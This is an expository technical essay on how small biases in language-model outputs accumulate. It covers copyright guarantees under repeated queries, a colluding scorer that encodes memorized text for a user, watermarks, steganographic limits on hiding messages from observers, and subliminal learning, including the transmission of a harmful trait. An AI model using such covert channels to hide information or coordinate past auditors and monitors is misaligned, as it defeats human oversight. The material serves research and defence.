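The KL budget can be at most about 1.5 nats if the chance of producing the 50-token passage is to stay below 1%. On average, no more than 15 tokens can then diverge by over 0.1 nats, whether the response has 200 tokens or 2,000. At nearly all the remaining tokens, the system is almost the same as the safe model. Imitating the risky model, at its usual divergence of 0.86 nats per token, would use up the budget in two tokens, and dividing the budget differently among tokens can't avoid this limit.

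This is a serious loss for someone who wants the risky model's knowledge, but much less so for an adversary who wants only a slight bias. Spread equally over 200 yes-or-no choices, 1.5 nats can still shift the probability of each answer by about six percentage points. The operator therefore gives up most of the risky model's benefit without preventing biases that add up across responses.

Max-divergence eases the dilemma in theory, since even a total of 155 nats would keep the passage's probability below 1%. But when a language model judged the writing, a version with a max-divergence budget of 83 nats for 200 tokens did no measurably better than the safe model alone.

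### A limit for every 50 tokens

A limit on short stretches of text works better against copying. Vijayavallabh built a version that caps the log-ratio of every run of up to 50 tokens, given all the text before it. Ordinary text from the risky model has a median log-ratio of about 40 nats per 50 tokens, far below the 160 nats of a typical protected passage, so a cap between the two allows much ordinary writing but not verbatim copying.

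With a cap of 40 nats, the system's chance of reproducing the median passage exactly at any given point is at most e^(40−159.8), or about one in 10^52. It copied nothing measurable from 100 memorized passages, and the judge scored its text slightly but reliably above the safe model's. With a cap of 80 nats, it copied about 3% of the words.

The guarantee is harder to use for passages with a few altered words, because nobody can directly calculate their total probability under the safe model. With a cap of 40 nats, estimating it by sampling would take more than 7 × 10^17 drafts to give any useful bound. The method also relies on the harm fitting into a short stretch of text, as a copied paragraph does, so it wouldn't stop a bias that builds up slowly over a long response or across many users.

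### When anchored decoding is more useful

As an alternative, Vijayavallabh proposes drawing several complete drafts from the safe model and choosing one, which limits how far the response can diverge, whatever its length. Language models did all the judging, and in the main comparison the best of 64 drafts clearly improved on a single draft, while anchored decoding at 0.5 nats per token did not improve on the safe model.

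Several other results favour anchored decoding. When Llama 3.1 8B Instruct received its prompts in the chat format it was trained for, anchored decoding tied with the 64 drafts at 2 nats per token and beat them at 3 nats and above. A model that had memorized protected text, used in the same way, began to copy at about 3.9 nats (uncertainty range 3.0 to 4.4). An allowance of 3 nats may therefore be useful in practice without noticeable copying, although the guarantee does not cover a 50-token passage at that level.

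Anchored decoding also did better than choosing among drafts on AlpacaEval, a standard set of user instructions, and when the draft method was limited to a similar amount of computing. It has a particular advantage on factual questions, because choosing among drafts can't add knowledge that the safe model lacks. Anchored decoding answered 61.8% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 19.0% for the chosen drafts. But that score required a limit of 20 nats per token, which made the system equivalent to the risky model.

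One result at a low allowance is more encouraging. He and colleagues use sampling settings that favour likely words and discourage repetition. With those settings and an allowance of only 0.5 nats per token, anchored decoding with the 8B model scored on average about eight points out of 100 higher than the safe model against a fixed opponent. The guarantee still sets a limit at this allowance, but a weak one, because it allows the median 50-token passage with a probability of up to 57%. With the 70B model, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

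## Copyright guarantees across many queries and users

The near access-freeness condition proposed by Vyas and colleagues and the anchored decoding of He and colleagues both limit each response separately. But a public service answers millions of prompts, and one person can ask many times or many people can combine their answers. The limit on the combined responses is then the sum of the individual limits.

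### Recovering a text from biased coin flips

Aloni Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that a model can satisfy the definition for every prompt, however small the limit, and still let a user recover all of its training data. (This is a different Cohen from the one who studied imitators.)

In the construction, the safe model ignores its prompt and outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability. The other model stores the training data as a string of bits. When the prompt is the number j, it outputs the jth bit of the data with probability slightly above one half. A limit of k bits, for k below 1, allows this probability to reach 2^k × 0.5, which is 53.6% when k = 0.1.

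One such answer reveals very little, but the user can ask for the same bit repeatedly and take the majority answer. The majority becomes reliable for the same reason that "yes" won the ballot. With about 4,300 repetitions per bit, the user has a 99% chance of recovering every bit of a 1,000-character (8,000-bit) passage. That takes about 34 million queries, which could come from a million accounts with 34 queries each. The user doesn't need to know anything about the passage beforehand.

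Each answer stays within its limit of 0.1 bits, but together the queries allow 3.4 million bits of divergence, far more than the passage's surprisal of 8,000 bits under the coin-flipping model. That model is artificial, but Cohen notes that the method also works with ordinary text. The model would hide the data by slightly biasing a hash (a short scrambled code computed from the text) of each response.

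As a remedy, Cohen defines protection by what a user ends up with after any number of queries. If a user would almost never copy a work when using a model trained without it, a model trained with it should rarely lead that user to copy it either. Cohen proves that differentially private training achieves this if no protected expression appears in more than one item of the training data. Such training limits how much any one item can change the model itself, so additional queries don't weaken the protection.

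However, the bound is loose. With 200,000 copyrighted works and a privacy parameter of ε = 5, it guarantees a copying risk below 10% only if users' chance of accidental copying with the clean model is at most about three in a billion. Cohen considers it feasible but expensive to build a suitable dataset of tens of thousands of items, and hopeless to build one large enough to train a leading model from scratch.

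### Trying again until it works

An attacker who wants a single infringing output can simply keep asking. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, independently of the others, then

probability of at least one success in m attempts = 1 − (1 − s)^m.

With s = 1%, 459 attempts give a 99% chance of success.

In *VA3*, Li, Shen and Kawaguchi (2023) trained image generators on copies of particular target images, then repeatedly tried to make them produce infringing images. They protected the generators with a version of Vyas and colleagues' filter, which rejects images that the generator is much more likely to produce than the safe model is. With the filter set to accept 5% of images, the target's original caption produced an infringing image 0.4% of the time in one attempt and 13.6% of the time in a hundred attempts. With prompts optimized for the attack, these rates were 8.5% and 77.4%.

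The formula predicts 33% and almost 100% for those two cases. The measured rates are probably lower because they are averages over five target images. If one image leaks often and the others hardly ever do, extra attempts mainly raise the chance of leaking that one image.

Cohen regards the results as strong evidence against the filter but points out two weaknesses. The attackers already had the target image, and someone who deliberately reproduces a known work is not the kind of user a copyright guarantee should protect. Li and colleagues also fixed the share of images the filter accepts, whereas the original version fixes the rejection threshold, so the original theorem doesn't directly apply.

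Repeating a query helps much less when each attempt has a negligible chance of reproducing the passage. Under a max-divergence limit of k nats, the probability that at least one of m attempts succeeds is at most m × e^k times the safe model's probability of producing the passage in one attempt. The typical 50-token passage in Vijayavallabh's tests has a surprisal of 159.8 nats, or a probability of about one in 10^69. If k is small, the chance remains negligible even after a billion attempts. But a passage can also leak in pieces across several responses.

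### Choosing among a safe model's drafts

Vijayavallabh's alternative to anchored decoding, returning one of n complete drafts from the safe model, is known as best-of-n selection. Its cost is easy to bound. Let Q(y) be the safe model's probability of response y, and P(y) the system's. The system can return y only if at least one draft is y. Each draft is y with probability Q(y), and the chance that at least one of n events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. Therefore

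P(y) ≤ n × Q(y), and ln( P(y)/Q(y) ) ≤ ln n.

When the system chooses among n drafts, the max-divergence is at most ln n nats for the whole response, whatever its length. With 64 drafts, that is 4.16 nats. The proof makes no assumption about how the system chooses, so the bound holds whether it uses a quality score, a vote, a random pick or an adversary's preference.

If the system always returns the highest-scoring draft and there are no ties, Mroueh's tighter KL bound, ln n − (n − 1)/n, also applies. For n = 64 drafts, it is 3.17 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is an upper bound, although researchers had often used it as the exact value. It is nearly exact when every individual response is improbable, as with long texts. For a fair coin it can be far too high, because the true divergence never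 exceeds 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

Now suppose that users send m queries and choose each one after seeing the earlier responses. Whatever has happened so far, the next n drafts are fresh samples from the safe model, so each response can again be at most n times as likely as under the safe model. Multiplying these factors gives

P(y₁, …, yₘ) ≤ n^m × Q(y₁, …, yₘ),

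and the total max-divergence is at most m ln n. Privacy researchers keep similar totals for repeated queries to a database.

The drafts must be sampled anew for each query. Suppose a system generates continuations of several drafts, picks one draft for its continuation, and then returns that stored continuation as the answer to the next query. The stored text is no longer a random sample from the safe model, so the bound can fail.

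### A limit of 38 queries

For the typical 50-token passage, 38 queries with 64 drafts each use 158.0 of the 159.8 nats. The guarantee then allows a probability of up to 17% that the responses together reveal the whole passage, compared with 0.3% at 37 queries. A 39th query brings the total to 162.2 nats, and the guarantee no longer limits that probability.

The allowance lasts longer with fewer drafts per query, covering 76 queries at eight drafts each. It runs out sooner for shorter texts. With 64 drafts per query, it covers seven queries for a typical 10-token passage and one for a typical trivia answer.

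The 38-query limit covers everyone who could pool their results, so 38 strangers who each ask one question and share the answers have used all of it. An operator can't tell which users might do this, so in practice the limit applies to the entire deployment. Vijayavallabh acknowledges that few public services would accept such a limit.

The cap matters if the scorer, the program that ranks the drafts, cooperates with a user. Suppose the scorer has memorized the passage and shares with the user a secret code that assigns each possible draft a number from 0 to 63. To send six bits of the passage, the scorer picks a draft whose number encodes them. Every response is ordinary text from the safe model, and none resembles the passage.

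When Vijayavallabh tried a code of this kind, one response carried 3.97 of the possible six bits. At that rate, and with ideal compression, the user could recover a typical 50-token passage from about 58 responses. The 38-query cap is therefore not much stricter than it needs to be to prevent a real attack.

A cruder attack used the scorer to reconstruct memorized passages one token per query, by choosing drafts that began with the right token. After 50 queries it had reconstructed none of 100 passages, because the right token was available on only 12.3% of the queries. By then, the guarantee no longer covered 88 of those passages.

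Vijayavallabh calls a scorer vetted if it neither contains the protected work nor takes instructions from the user. Such a scorer can't steer its choices toward the passage, so in practice the operator can drop the cap. But the operator can't use the guarantee to tell whether a scorer is vetted, because the proof applies to every scorer and gives the same bound, m ln n, whether or not the scorer colludes. Someone has to check where the scorer's training data came from and make sure the scorer never receives the user's prompt. The operator then has to trust a component of the system, which the limit was supposed to make unnecessary.

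### Testing the safe model by sampling

Each bound is a multiple of the safe model's own probability of copying. For near-copies, which alter a few words of a passage, an auditor has to estimate that probability by sampling. If N drafts from the safe model contain no near-copy, the probability that any given draft is one is below 3/N with 95% confidence. A system that picks from n drafts then has a probability of at most 3n/N of producing a near-copy.

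For 64 drafts and a bound of 1%, the auditor needs 19,200 samples, which take about seven minutes on one A100 GPU. Testing a catalogue of 100,000 works would take around 12,000 GPU-hours.

That result covers only one response to the tested prompt. The bound for m responses is m times as large, so a 1% bound reaches 100% at 100 responses and no longer guarantees anything. To keep the total risk below 1% over a million responses, the auditor would need about 19 billion samples for each work, which would take 120,000 GPU-hours. Even this would cover only near-copies within a single response, not passages that leak in pieces across several responses.

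The choice of prompt also matters. Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorized protected text in training, copied nothing when prompted with 14 tokens from a book, but copied from 31 of 50 passages when prompted with 150 tokens. An auditor who tested only short prompts would have missed this copying.

Selecting among drafts can increase copying if the safe model is contaminated, meaning it was trained on protected text. Vijayavallabh deliberately trained safe models on protected passages, and an adversarial scorer choosing among 64 drafts increased their copying by up to seven times. With uncontaminated models, the same kind of scorer produced no near-copies of any of 100 passages.

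Elkin-Koren, Hacohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Copyright be Reduced to Privacy?*, point out that a "safe" model trained without a book may still learn the book's expression from other works that contain it. Closeness to the safe model can therefore be too lenient a test of infringement. It can also be too strict, because requiring it may suppress short quotations, parodies and other fair uses that copyright law permits.

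### A million choices between two drafts

Choosing the better of two drafts is the smallest step beyond using the safe model unchanged. For long responses, each choice adds about ln 2 − 1/2, or 0.193, nats of KL divergence. A million such choices add up to about 193,000 nats. In the ballot example, a divergence of 2 nats was enough for an adversary to win the vote 97.7% of the time.

The bound doesn't depend on what the scorer prefers, whether that is the more accurate draft or the one that recommends a needless warranty. For a yes-or-no question, a scorer that picks "yes" whenever either draft contains it raises the probability of "yes" from 50% to 75%. This produces a divergence of 0.131 nats per answer and adds 250,000 "yes" votes among a million voters. An auditor who sees only the total divergence can't tell whether the operator used the scorer to improve quality or to shift votes.

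A deployment budget of 2 nats would prevent the landslide, but it would also prevent nearly all useful selection. If the operator decided in advance which answers get a second draft, the budget would cover only ten of the million. If each answer instead had a small probability ε of getting a second draft, its divergence would be only about ε²/6 nats. The budget would then cover about 3,500 answers, which is still only 0.35% of the total.

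Vetting the scorer for copyright doesn't solve this problem. A scorer that has had no access to protected books and doesn't take the prompt as input can still give higher scores to drafts that begin with "yes". This requires no secret code and no coordination with or among the voters.

### Protection, queries, quality and cost

None of the configurations that Vijayavallabh tested combined protection that an auditor can check, a practical number of queries, competitive quality and acceptable cost.

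With 64 drafts and a capable but unvetted scorer, responses scored about 10 points out of 100 higher than single drafts from the safe model. But the guarantee held for only 38 queries, and generating the drafts took 21.8 times as much server capacity as anchored decoding. Users would wait only 0.22 to 0.51 times as long as with anchored decoding, because a server can generate the drafts together and doesn't have to run the larger model.

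With a vetted scorer, a query cap was no longer needed in practice, but the gain fell to about four points under one AI judge. Under a second judge, the gain was about one point, which is too small to distinguish from chance. Selection with only two drafts needed less computing than anchored decoding but scored about three points lower. Anchored decoding at 0.5 nats per token did not improve on the safe model, and its guarantee covers the typical passage for only one query.

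For some tasks, the system can replace the scorer with a majority vote among drafts. Voting among 32 drafts raised one safe model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 32% to 55%. This removes the risk of a scorer colluding with a user, but it works only when the system can compare answers, and it took 5.75 times as many model runs as anchored decoding.

These results come from small models. The largest safe model that passed the copying tests, Comma-7B, has 7 billion parameters and is far less capable than the leading models. A stronger safe model might change the results. AI judges made all the quality comparisons, and the main judge gave the same verdict on only about a third of the pairs when the order within each pair was reversed. The copying tests covered novels but no lyrics, whole poems or computer code. Vijayavallabh doesn't know where one would get a safe model that is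 both uncontaminated and as capable as the leading models.

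## Text watermarks: a small bias in every token

Some AI companies deliberately build a small, coordinated bias into everything their models write. This bias, called a text watermark, is a statistical pattern in the model's choice of words. Readers don't notice it, but anyone with the right secret key can use it to check whether a text came from that model. As in the ballot example, many slight biases add up to a strong total effect, though here the purpose is harmless.

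### Green and red tokens

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, proposed a simple scheme. It repeats the same steps for every token:

1. The language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary.
2. The watermarking software turns the previous token into a seed for a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary at random into a green half and a red half.
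4. The software multiplies the probability of every green token by a fixed factor, then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1.
5. It draws the next token from the altered probabilities.

The detector doesn't need the language model. It rebuilds the lists from the text and counts the green tokens. In T tokens of ordinary text, about half are green, with a standard deviation of √T/2, so the detector computes

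z = (green tokens − T/2) / (√T/2).

Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z is above 4, which happens by chance about three times in 100,000.

Suppose the watermark raises the share of green tokens from 50% to 60%. (A factor of 1.5 does this if the two halves start out equally likely.) The KL divergence of one token is then

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.02 nats.

A single token provides almost no evidence of a watermark. But 400 watermarked tokens contain an expected 240 green ones, compared with 200 in unwatermarked text. The standard deviation is 10, so the excess is four standard deviations, and the evidence totals about 8 nats. About half of watermarked texts this long would pass the threshold, as would nearly all of those twice as long.

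Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly tested stronger settings. With a factor of about 7.4, texts of 200 tokens contained 159.5 green tokens on average, and the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. Most of those it missed had low entropy, often because the model was repeating something it had memorized. For example, a model will write "Obama" after "Barack" whichever list the word is on.

The bias is hard to remove because it is in every token. In a stricter version that bans red tokens entirely, even if someone who knows the lists changes 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way, the detection score z is still about 6.3.

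An outsider with enough text can discover the bias without the key by tabulating which tokens follow a particular word too often. This works because the previous token alone determines the lists. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest using several secret keys and picking one at random for each text, with every word green under exactly half of the keys. Each text is then as biased as before, but word frequencies averaged over many texts show no bias.

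### A watermark that leaves the probabilities alone

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) describes a scheme that keeps the model's probabilities as they are and changes only the source of the random numbers. The scheme treats text as a string of bits. In the simplest version, which works for a single response, the software has one secret number between 0 and 1 for each bit. It writes a 1 if the secret number is no larger than the model's probability of a 1, and a 0 otherwise. If that probability is 0.7, a secret number of 0.4 produces a 1 and 0.9 produces a 0.

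The secret numbers are uniformly random, so the bit is 1 exactly 70% of the time. Anyone without the numbers sees the model's ordinary distribution. Anyone who has them can see that small numbers go with 1s and large numbers with 0s. The detector gives each bit a score based on its secret number u:

score = ln(1/u) for a 1, and ln(1/(1 − u)) for a 0.

Unrelated text scores 1 per bit on average. Watermarked text averages 1 plus the bit's entropy in nats, or 1.69 for a bit as unpredictable as a coin flip. A bit the model was certain to write averages 1, the same as in unrelated text, so a text needs some entropy to carry the watermark. The 2026 paper *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* therefore offers a robust watermark only for outputs that contain a long enough stretch of unpredictable tokens.

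The divergence from the model's ordinary distribution is therefore zero for anyone who doesn't have the secret numbers. Given those numbers, every bit is determined, so the divergence equals the entropy of the whole response.

Reusing the secret numbers would reveal the watermark. Each response would look normal on its own, but a user who repeated a prompt would get the same answer every time. The divergence would consist entirely of the total correlation between responses. Christ and colleagues solve this by generating the opening of each response with ordinary randomness. Once the opening is unpredictable enough to be unique, the software computes fresh secret numbers from it and the key.

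"Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models" proves that no efficient test can tell its watermarked model from the original without the key, even if the tester chooses any number of prompts and adapts them to earlier answers. The proof relies on the standard cryptographic assumption that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, an auditor without the key could not detect the watermark even by collecting a million outputs.

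The same proof limits what such a bias can achieve. *SoK* (2024), a survey of watermarking, explains that an undetectable scheme must preserve every efficiently computable measure of quality, including measures taken across many outputs. The argument also applies to the number of "yes" answers among a million voters. If the scheme changed that number noticeably, counting the answers would reveal the scheme. An undetectable bias can therefore coordinate outputs with someone who has the key, but it can't noticeably change the vote count. This holds only if the key is random, so the guarantee doesn't cover someone who picks a key because of the outputs it will produce.

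### SynthID-Text and the Gemini trial

Google DeepMind's watermark, SynthID-Text, chooses each token in a knockout tournament, as Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) describe in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*. The software draws candidates from the model's ordinary probabilities and pairs them up. It gives each candidate a score of zero or one, computed from a secret key, the candidate and the last four tokens. The candidate with the higher score in each pair wins, with ties broken at random. The winners meet in the next round, with new scores. The experiments generally used 30 rounds.

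One round works like choosing the better of two drafts, except that the scorer is secret and random. Suppose "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, "overcast" wins 75% of the time. It wins 25% of the time if the scores are reversed and 50% if they are equal. These cases average out to 50%, so the round doesn't change the word's overall probability, but someone with the key can see the bias. Matches between three candidates would distort the average, because a word drawn twice would no longer be twice as likely to win as a word drawn once.

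The average is right only if the scores are fresh. When the same four tokens appear again, the scores repeat and would introduce the same bias, so the software skips the watermark whenever a four-token context recurs within a response. This preserves the distribution of each single response but makes different responses somewhat less varied, which someone could in principle notice by comparing them. A stronger setting also checks for contexts from earlier responses, but it needs more computing and can make the watermark harder to detect. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, report a similar lack of variety in another scheme that leaves single outputs undistorted, and propose a more varied replacement.

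To test whether users would notice the watermark, Google sent a random fraction of live Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equivalent number to an unwatermarked one. Dathathri and colleagues analysed about 20 million responses. With the watermark, the share of thumbs-up ratings was 0.01% higher and the share of thumbs-down ratings was 0.02% lower. Both differences could easily have been due to chance. In a smaller experiment, raters compared watermarked and unwatermarked answers to 3,000 questions and had no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality.

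The trial is good evidence that the watermark doesn't make responses worse. It also shows that even a large number of people's ratings can reveal little about a bias if they measure something else. These ratings measured quality, which is unrelated to the secret scores.

Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to ETV Bharat's *How AI-Generated Text Can Be Detected Using Invisible Watermarks* (2026), and OpenAI has promised to extend its marking to text. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic adopted it to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which has required providers to mark AI-generated content since 2 August 2026. Around 190 organizations have signed the accompanying code of practice. Claude models launched in the EU on or after 2 August mark their text from the start, according to Anthropic's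 *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region. In August, the company planned to extend the watermark to older models over the following months and to offer a detection service.

Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the concern that a press release written by a person could carry an AI signature after Claude only tidied it up. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves very little for the watermark to attach to. The green-list arithmetic supports this. If a model supplies 20 of a text's 400 tokens and 60% of those are green, the text has two more green tokens than expected by chance, far less than the standard deviation of 10. In a translation, the model chooses every word, so the whole text can carry the watermark.

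### Knowing which direction to test

An adversary's total divergence is also the expected evidence against it, but only for an observer who tests for the specific bias it introduced. In the ballot example, the signal was two standard deviations. Suppose an auditor doesn't know which question the adversary cares about and checks 1,000 of them, each with a million answers. Even if the system is unbiased, about 23 questions will have results at least that far above their expected values by chance, so the ballot measure won't stand out.

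To pick out one true direction among N candidates, an auditor needs a total of roughly ln N nats. For 1,000 candidates that is 6.9 nats, or a signal of about 3.7 standard deviations. The total grows slowly as candidates are added, so an auditor with complete records can test a long list of them, such as every ballot measure, political party and product the operator sells. The auditor can find a bias with a public effect this way if it is large enough and the auditor thinks of the right question.

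A secret key makes the list too long to search. A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, and the logarithm of that number is 88.7 nats. At 0.02 nats per token, about 4,400 tokens contain enough evidence to identify the right key. But without a shortcut, the observer has to try the keys one by one, and no computer could finish. An observer with unlimited computing power could, which is why *SoK* notes that no watermark can be undetectable to such an observer.

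### The square-root law

An observer who knows exactly what to look for can still miss a signal that is spread thinly enough. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking data, such as a photograph, called the cover. Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, summarizes its limit as a square-root law, under which the amount of information someone can hide securely grows only as the square root of the space available in the cover.

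In the simplest version, the cover is n random bits, and the message makes about m of them slightly more or less likely to be 1. For large enough n, counting the 1s exposes the message with near certainty if m grows faster than √n, but no detector does much better than guessing if m grows more slowly.

The square-root rule from the ballot example explains this. Changing m bits out of n shifts the overall frequency of 1s by an amount proportional to m/n, so

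total divergence ∝ n × (m/n)² = m²/n.

The total stays constant only if m grows in proportion to √n.

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, prove a similar law for radio. A sender transmits a faint signal to a receiver while a warden tries to decide whether there is anything but noise. If the signal has power P and the warden's noise has power σ², each reading has a divergence of about P²/(4σ⁴) nats. By the chain rule, n readings have n times as much. If the total is K nats, Pinsker's inequality gives

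probability of a false alarm + probability of a miss ≥ 1 − √(K/2).

Blind guessing gives a sum of 1. To keep K fixed as n grows, the sender must reduce the power in proportion to 1/√n. The receiver's information from each reading is roughly proportional to the power, so n readings give a total proportional to n × 1/√n, or √n. Bash and colleagues also prove that a sender who tries to make this total grow faster than √n will either be caught or be unable to get the message through reliably.

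With K = 0.02 nats, the two error probabilities add up to at least 0.9. A warden who starts out with even odds will then be right at most 55% of the time. If the receiver and the warden have the same amount of noise, the sender can transmit about √(nK) nats:

| Number of signals or answers | Hidden message by radio (bits) | Extra "yes" answers in a ballot at 0.02 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 10 |
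| 1,000,000 | 200 | 100 |
| 100,000,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |

As the number of signals grows, the hidden share of each one shrinks toward zero, but the total amount of hidden information keeps growing. Two hundred bits are more than enough for a 128-bit encryption key. If every token counts as a signal, a million responses of 500 tokens each provide 500 million signals, which can hide about 4,500 bits by the same rule. The limit is slightly higher for text because the receiver reads it without noise. Bash and colleagues put this steganographic limit at √n × log n.

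The law also applies beyond coin flips and radio. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) extends it to a broad class of noisy channels. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* extends it to covers in which each element depends on the one before. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* tests it on three real hiding methods, and Ker reports that the performance of detectors at the time followed it.

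### When the law fails

The law assumes that hiding a message disturbs the cover's distribution. If the sender can match that distribution perfectly, the hidden message can grow in direct proportion to n. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* describes a perfect match as unlikely for complex covers such as digital media, because nobody knows their exact distribution. Language models are an exception because the software that draws the tokens has the exact probability of each one, which allows Christ and colleagues to leave the distribution intact. The square-root law is therefore not a dependable limit on how much a language model's outputs can hide.

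The observer also has to know the reference distribution precisely. Bash and colleagues assume that the warden knows the exact statistics of the noise. An auditor who knows the normal rate of "yes" answers only to within 0.2 percentage points can't establish a tilt of 0.1 points, however many answers there are, so the adversary's extra votes grow in proportion to n. According to *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), a sender who hides information in the timing of items in a queue can also keep up a constant rate, given a large enough secret key. By contrast, *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) notes that covert radio is impossible if the warden's channel has no noise.

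Sender and receiver usually need a shared secret, except on some channels where the receiver gets a clearer signal than the warden. In Ker's setting, the secret's length must grow at least in proportion to the message's, or an accurate detector exists. This requirement is a weak obstacle for AI systems because copies of a model already share billions of parameters. The receiver could also be another model that picks up a trait by training on the outputs.

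The adversary has to know in advance how many outputs the observer will examine. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* notes that repeating a covert transmission makes detection more likely. A signal planned to total 0.02 nats over a million outputs reaches 2 nats after a hundred repetitions. But the observer benefits only by pooling the evidence from all of those outputs. Ker called pooling evidence from many covers a very practical problem, and in 2010 knew of no good general strategy for it.

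All of these results concern an observer who sees only the outputs. Trusted software can limit hidden messages much more tightly if it draws the outputs itself from probabilities the model submits. Whatever secret the model uses, it can then affect the outputs only by changing those probabilities. On average, a hidden message can't contain more nats than the sum of the resulting divergences. If the software holds that sum to 0.02 nats over a million outputs, the message is limited to an average of 0.02 nats. In the radio example, a warden who sees only the signals can miss about 140 nats at the same nominal divergence. However, the software has to generate the random numbers honestly, because an undetectable watermark is inserted through them.

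## Subliminal learning: a trait passed on through harmless-looking training data

Training a language model on a text can add up the small biases in it without the secret key that a watermark detector needs. In distillation, developers train one model on another's outputs, and the second model can acquire a trait that none of those outputs expresses. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and named it subliminal learning.

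### Owls in number sequences

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers give a language model, the teacher, a trait. Usually they add a standing instruction such as "You love owls."
2. They ask the teacher to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discard every reply that contains anything but numbers and separators.
3. They train a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining replies, without showing it the instruction.
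4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, in 50 different wordings.

When the teacher was based on GPT-4.1, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, versus 12% without this training, according to MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026). The effect also occurs when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning instead of numbers.

Training on any list of numbers might change a model's answers, so researchers also train control students on numbers from a teacher without the trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) repeated the experiment with the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B and ruled out the training procedure as the cause.

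Harmful behaviour can spread in the same way. Researchers trained teacher models to give harmful answers, and these models passed the tendency on to student models through numbers, even after a filter removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. The headline of Hughes (2026), *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, quotes one student model's answer.

The researchers planted all of these traits on purpose. The instruction changes the probabilities of some numbers as a side effect, and because the teacher has the same instruction for every reply, the changes tend to be in the same direction. The experiments don't show a teacher choosing its numbers to influence a student, or models coordinating by themselves.

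### One training step

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about students that start from the same weights as the teacher (weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts). *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) restates the core of the theorem in a few lines.

Let Δ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output scores then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where the matrix J records how much each score changes with each weight. If the student trains to reduce the squared difference, its first step is

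change in the student's weights = η JᵀJΔ,

where η is a small positive step size. Multiplying this by Δ shows whether the step points toward the teacher:

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0.

The result is a squared length, so it can't be negative. The step points at least partly toward the teacher whenever Δ changed the teacher's outputs on that prompt, even if the prompt has nothing to do with the trait. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the product no longer has to be a squared length and can be negative.

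The theorem covers only one small step. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) points out that later steps start from different weights, where the guarantee may not hold. The theorem also doesn't directly cover a teacher that gets its trait from an instruction, because its weights haven't changed and Δ is zero.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for that case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that the instruction acts much like a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers added to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the training data eliminated nearly all the effect. Undoing the corresponding change in the student removed more than half of it.

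### From single examples to a trait

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, trace the effect to small differences in the likelihood of each reply. For each one they calculate

gap = ln(probability with the trait instruction) − average of ln(probability with a neutral instruction),

where the average covers several neutral wordings. The gap is negative for some of the teacher's replies, but its average is the KL divergence from the neutral model, averaged over the wordings. A per-output limit would therefore cap the same quantity that pushes the student toward the trait.

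A single example's gap only weakly predicted how far training on that example moved the student toward the trait, with correlations between 0.05 and 0.27. Liu and colleagues then sorted examples into ten groups by gap and trained one student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and its student's total movement was 0.77 to 0.85. Part of this increase comes from averaging, which cancels much of the noise in single examples, but training on many examples also cancels much of that noise.

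Researchers disagree about which features of the numbers transmit the trait. Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers* suggests that certain numbers are "entangled" with the word "owl", so that raising the probability of one also raises the probability of the other. Later work, which Blank and colleagues summarize, found that the effect persists without the entangled numbers and comes from the few places where teachers with different favourite animals would choose different next tokens.

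Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested whether the frequencies of the numbers are enough to pass on the trait. They replaced every number in the training replies with one drawn independently at random, matching how often the teacher began a reply with each number. Students trained on these artificial lists still acquired 40% to 92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. So for some models, much of the signal is a shift in how often each number appears, like a watermark's surplus of green tokens.

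### An estimate for one reply

The following figures are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose each reply contains ten numbers, and the instruction raises the share of a favoured group of numbers from 10% to 12%. The KL divergence per number is

0.12 × ln(0.12/0.10) + 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.90) ≈ 0.0021 nats,

so a reply has about 0.021 nats and a dataset of 10,000 replies about 210. A per-reply limit of 0.1 nats would let this teacher through unchanged.

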